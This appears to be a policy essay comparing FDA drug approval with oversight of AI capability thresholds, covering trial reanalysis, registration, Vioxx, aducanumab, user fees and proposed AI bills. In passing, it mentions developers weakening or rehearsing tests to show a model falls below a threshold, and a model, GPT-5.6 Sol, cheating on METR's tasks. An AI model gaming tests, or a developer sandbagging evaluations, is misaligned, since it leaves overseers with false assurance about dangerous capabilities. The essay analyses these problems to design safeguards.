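Outsiders with security clearances could check a classified threshold without publishing it. Congress could require CAISSI to write a finding within three days of any restriction, with a classified annex if necessary, and let a judge or the Government Accountability Office read both. The finding would have to state whether the model gives attackers anything they can't get elsewhere, which is the question the Amazon report raised.

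Britain could help test AI models for nuclear weapons hazards, since it already shares some weapons secrets with the United States. If each country's laboratory re-marked a random sample of the other's tests, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat, an agency that skewed its marking to suit a minister or a company would risk exposure by people outside its government. The agencies could also publish how many models they had tested and how many had crossed the threshold. Those counts would show whether any model ever crosses it, and would reveal nothing about weapons.

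## How drug regulators work with data produced by the companies they regulate

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works, and nearly all the evidence comes from the company. The FDA tells the company what evidence it needs to see, checks what the company sends, and can refuse to approve the drug.

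In 1938 Congress first required drug companies to show that their drugs were safe, after one company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent and more than 100 people died. Companies pay for the trials because they will collect the profits. In 2018 Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated the median cost of a decisive trial at $19 million. Most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a government that ran the trials would have to pay for all those failures. It would also have to choose which companies' drugs to test.

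Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe drug regulation as approval regulation, in which the law requires tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether a product may be sold. Drug companies test more than they otherwise would because the regulator demands more certainty than they do. They also have a reason to behave well, since most of their future profits depend on drugs the agency has not yet approved.

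Under the 1938 law, an application to sell a drug took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a fixed time, initially 60 days. When an American company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more data. Meanwhile, the company gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" product. After thalidomide caused deformities in thousands of children born abroad, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring the FDA's explicit approval and proof that a drug works.

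### One application, step by step

Before a company gives a new drug to people, it must send the FDA its trial plans and laboratory results, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. The FDA therefore usually knows whether the company ran a test. In Dye's model of disclosure, by contrast, bad news stays hidden because outsiders don't know whether a test was run.

The company sponsoring a drug trial and the regulator discuss its design, including which patients to include, what to compare the drug with, and which outcome will decide whether the drug worked (the endpoint). In the late 1960s, expert panels reviewed drugs already on sale and found that Panalba, a popular antibiotic combination made by Upjohn, worked no better than one of its ingredients. Upjohn defended it with doctors' testimonials and sales figures. The FDA then defined a well-controlled trial in its regulations, and a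 court upheld its decision against Panalba in 1970. Since 1997, companies have been able to get the FDA's written agreement to a trial design.

A drug's sponsor must fix its plan for analysing trial results before it learns which patients got the drug. The classic warning is a trial of Anturane, a gout drug. In 1978, the drug appeared to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack, but FDA reviewers found that the investigators had excluded some patients who died and had classified causes of death in ways that favoured the drug. The agency refused to approve it for that use.

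**Patient-level data and reanalysis.** The reviewers could find those errors only because they had individual patients' records. The FDA now receives electronic data on each patient, and its statisticians rerun the main analyses. Europe's drug regulator has traditionally relied more on the sponsor's own analysis and began a pilot with raw data only in 2022. Reanalysis matters because sponsors control most of the process. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academics entered the data without the sponsor or its contractor.

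**Public registration.** In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for concealing trials in which its antidepressant Paxil had failed to help children and had raised concerns about suicidal behaviour. Medical journals then refused to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required sponsors to register most trials and post their results.

**Site inspection.** The FDA set up its inspection programme in the 1970s after finding serious faults in companies' laboratory studies. Later, inspectors checking a trial of the antibiotic Ketek found that a doctor who had enrolled about 400 patients had committed fraud, and she went to prison. But inspections are rare. The health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005.

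For difficult cases, the FDA convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the sponsor and the agency's own reviewers in public and then vote. The agency expanded these committees in the 1960s and 1970s, when critics doubted its scientific expertise. The vote doesn't bind the agency, and its reliability depends on the information the committee receives. In 2003 the FDA presented the Ketek trial to a committee without mentioning the fraud in it, because a criminal investigation was under way.

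Trials are usually too small to reveal rare harms, so after approval the agency collects reports of side effects and can ask for more studies. This is the weakest step. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

### What companies publish and what the agency sees

In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's judgments of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the versions of those trials in medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the main results.

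| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have found that 94% of the antidepressant trials were positive, while the FDA judged that 51% were. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average, though the exaggeration varied by drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the effect in the FDA's data was 10% lower than the published one for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% lower for nefazodone.

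*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* examines a larger set of 105 trials. In ten of them, the published article made a failed trial look successful by omitting unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one. Readers could discover this only from the FDA's reviews, which recorded the original plan. The FDA's released documents can also be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that they omitted the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo.

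Reporting has improved since then. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that companies had accurately published nearly half of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, up from about a tenth for the older drugs. Mandatory registration may explain part of the change, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other causes.

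*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which pools medical research. The review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results for effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. An earlier version, summarised in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, had also found that sponsored studies reported fewer harms, but the 2017 review found no clear difference in harms.

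Companies may simply sponsor trials of drugs that are more likely to work. But the review found that industry trials were no worse on standard measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to groups, so a reader who checks only those measures will miss any bias. A sponsor can get a good result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak rival or with the wrong dose of a strong one, much as an AI developer can get a low score on a cyber test by not giving the model a debugger.

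### Vioxx and aducanumab

Merck's painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in 2000, found that patients taking it had fewer stomach problems than patients taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but several times as many heart attacks. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. In September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx, a trial against a placebo showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it.

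The 2000 journal article on Vioxx left out three heart attacks, although the FDA knew about them. Using documents from lawsuits, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal reported in 2008 that an April 2001 analysis by Merck had found about three times as many deaths on Vioxx as on placebo in two trials of patients with memory problems. In July 2001 the company sent the FDA a different analysis that made the gap look much smaller. Merck denied misleading the agency.

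The FDA had the heart attack figures from Merck's VIGOR trial of the painkiller Vioxx, and an advisory committee discussed them in February 2001. A warning did not reach the drug's label until April 2002 because the FDA could not order a label change and had to negotiate with Merck. In 2007 Congress gave the agency the power to order such changes and to require studies after approval.

There were also some signs of capture. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his findings on Vioxx. In 2005 a committee voted 17–15 that Vioxx could be sold again. Ten of its 32 members had ties to makers of this type of drug, and nine of those ten voted yes. But that vote can't explain the earlier delay, and Vioxx never returned to the market. A lack of evidence and legal power explains most of what went wrong.

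With aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, the FDA did have the data. Biogen stopped two identical trials in March 2019 when they seemed bound to fail. After some later results were added, one trial showed a 22% slower decline in patients on a high dose, and the other showed no benefit. An FDA statistician argued that this did not prove that the drug worked. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of the advisory committee accepted the favourable trial as the main evidence of effectiveness.

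The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency had told the committee that it was not relying on amyloid. Three committee members resigned. Congressional investigators later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in a year, not all of them properly recorded. The agency and the company had also prepared a joint briefing document for the committee.

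Managers overruled staff who had checked the evidence, and Biogen gained a great deal, which points towards capture. But patients' groups also pushed hard for approval, and officials may have sincerely believed that people with a fatal disease deserved the chance. In 2022 a similar drug, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, so the amyloid theory was not absurd. The case falls short of Carpenter's standard, mainly because nobody has shown that Biogen's efforts changed officials' minds.

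The officials who judged Biogen's case for aducanumab had spent a year helping the company build it, so more data would not have prevented the decision. A second decision-maker did limit the harm: Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen dropped it in 2024.

### Industry fees

Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's review of their applications since 1992, and the fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. Congress introduced the fees when reviews often took about two years and AIDS patients were protesting at the delays. In return, the FDA promised to meet deadlines. It currently has ten months to complete a standard review of a new drug after accepting the application. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs.

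A sponsor owes the fee whatever the agency decides. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, said the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes". Industry has more influence over the terms. The law lapses every five years unless Congress renews it, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with industry before each renewal. Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* reports that the agency published its proposed commitments for 2028–2032 in August. The agency will lose the fees if Congress doesn't renew them by 30 September 2027.

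Studies suggest that review deadlines matter more than who pays for the reviews. In 2003 Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews had become faster because the FDA had more staff, regardless of who paid them. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of their data. That year Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. The case for a firm deadline is weaker for dangerous AI models than for new drugs, because a short delay to a model mostly causes commercial losses, while delaying a drug also kills patients.

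### The agency in 2025 and 2026

The FDA lost about 3,500 staff in early 2025. BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship* reports that ten people had led the agency's two main review centres by May 2026, when the commissioner, Marty Makary, left. Hiring has been slow. By the end of September, the drug centre had gained a net ten employees and the centre for biological products had lost 36. In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported more than 1,000 vacancies. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Makary's temporary successor has resigned too, and that Sara Brenner will replace him.

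The advisory committees also weakened. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* counts seven meetings that year, against an average of 12 in the previous four. The agency went against three of the seven votes, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024. At that earlier rate, at least three disagreements in seven votes would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The committees then stopped considering drugs for nine months. In July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, which the health secretary favoured, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand.

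Makary had also created vouchers that cut reviews to one or two months for drugs that met "national priorities". A council of political appointees oversaw these reviews. Wingrove and Abutaleb report critics' fears that the programme would favour companies that met the president's demands, such as lowering prices, in *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*. Twelve of the 22 chosen drugs have been approved. The council is now dormant and new applications are not advancing, according to sources and internal documents. However, in BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*, an FDA spokesperson says that work on the programme continues.

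If the critics are right, the pressure came more from politicians than from industry, and companies could gain by pleasing the White House instead of producing better evidence. The effect on decisions is harder to see. BioSpace (2026), in *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026*, counted 79 decisions in the first half of the year, down from 85 a year earlier, but more approvals of novel drugs. These counts don't show whether the decisions were right, which may take years to emerge. Outsiders may also have less information to judge by, because the FDA appears to have paused publishing its rejection letters (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

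### What carries over to AI thresholds

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make drug approval workable, including a product that stays the same, harms that testers know how to measure, and tests that the regulator can see. They concluded in 2024 that frontier AI did not yet meet these conditions, though it might later. Some of the FDA's safeguards depend on them much less than others do.

Registration carries over best to AI, because it needs neither a licence nor an agreed endpoint. A developer would file the model version, tasks, tools and number of attempts before running any test it will use to claim that a model is below a threshold. A drug trial needs hospitals and hundreds of patients, but a cyber test may take an afternoon on the developer's own computers, so the developer could rehearse in secret and register only the test it expects to pass. Officials would have to check computing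 records for rehearsals, and could refuse to count unregistered results, as the medical journals did.

A fixed analysis plan is just as easy to adopt. It would have settled in advance how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, a choice that moved METR's estimate from 11 hours to more than 270.

Complete test logs are the equivalent of patient-level data from a drug trial. An AI regulator could check company results more thoroughly than the FDA, whose statisticians can reanalyse a trial but can't repeat it. With access to the model, the regulator could rerun a sample of the tests within days, adding a debugger if the original tests lacked one, and see whether the results changed.

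Agreeing on a design is much harder without an endpoint. Nobody can test for the real outcome, a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid, so testers use substitutes such as practice networks. Drug regulators call these substitutes surrogate endpoints, and they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. When a trial counted deaths in 1989, more than twice as many patients had died on two of the drugs as on placebo. An AI regulator will have to accept surrogates, but it should say which ones it is using and revise them when real incidents contradict them.

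A drug company has to show that its drug has an effect, so a small or careless trial usually hurts its own case. But a weak test helps an AI developer claiming that its model is below a capability threshold, because the test is more likely to miss the capability. The FDA faced the same problem with side effects, which a weak trial can also miss. In 2008, after evidence that the diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks, it began requiring makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an 80% increase in heart risk before approval. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to rule out a stated success rate on a dangerous task. At 95% confidence, ten failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 26%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the tools and prompts used in the test.

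Inspection could in principle work for AI too, since an official can visit a developer and compare its logs with its report. The Gujarat audits showed why inspectors should not depend on the developer for their next contract. Advisory committees could also work, with the limits seen at the FDA. An official outside the agency should choose the members, and the agency should have to tell them everything it knows, including any fraud. For nuclear and some cyber thresholds, the members would need security clearances.

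Follow-up has to change the most for AI, because an approved drug stays the same while a developer may retrain its model or give it new tools several times within a few months. The FDA has begun to deal with this problem in medical devices that contain AI. Since 2022, the law has let device makers get advance approval for a plan that states which changes they may make and how they will test them. An AI developer could similarly agree in advance which changes trigger a retest. At $100,000 per retest, as in the earlier cyber example, monthly retests would cost $1.2 million a year. Unlike a drug company, a developer cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded, so for open-weight models the checks before release matter more than any follow-up.

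Nearly all these safeguards work because a sponsor can't sell a drug without approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI companies lack this incentive and often treat fines as a routine business expense. No AI model needs a licence in the United States, although export controls forced Fable 5 off the market for a time. Commenting on that episode, the Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval for AI, calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". It considers this in some ways worse than a formal system because officials published no reasons and companies had no real way to appeal.

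Congress could grant the missing power in several ways. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). That puts the burden of proof on the government, which has less of the evidence than the company does. At the other extreme, a bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders would require a federal permit for work on advanced AI and let a new department decide what counts as advanced, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

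The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, is closest to drug approval. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model, with information on its training and safety tests, before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could take 30 more. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The drug law had a similar default until 1962, but Kelsey could repeatedly restart the review period by asking for more data.
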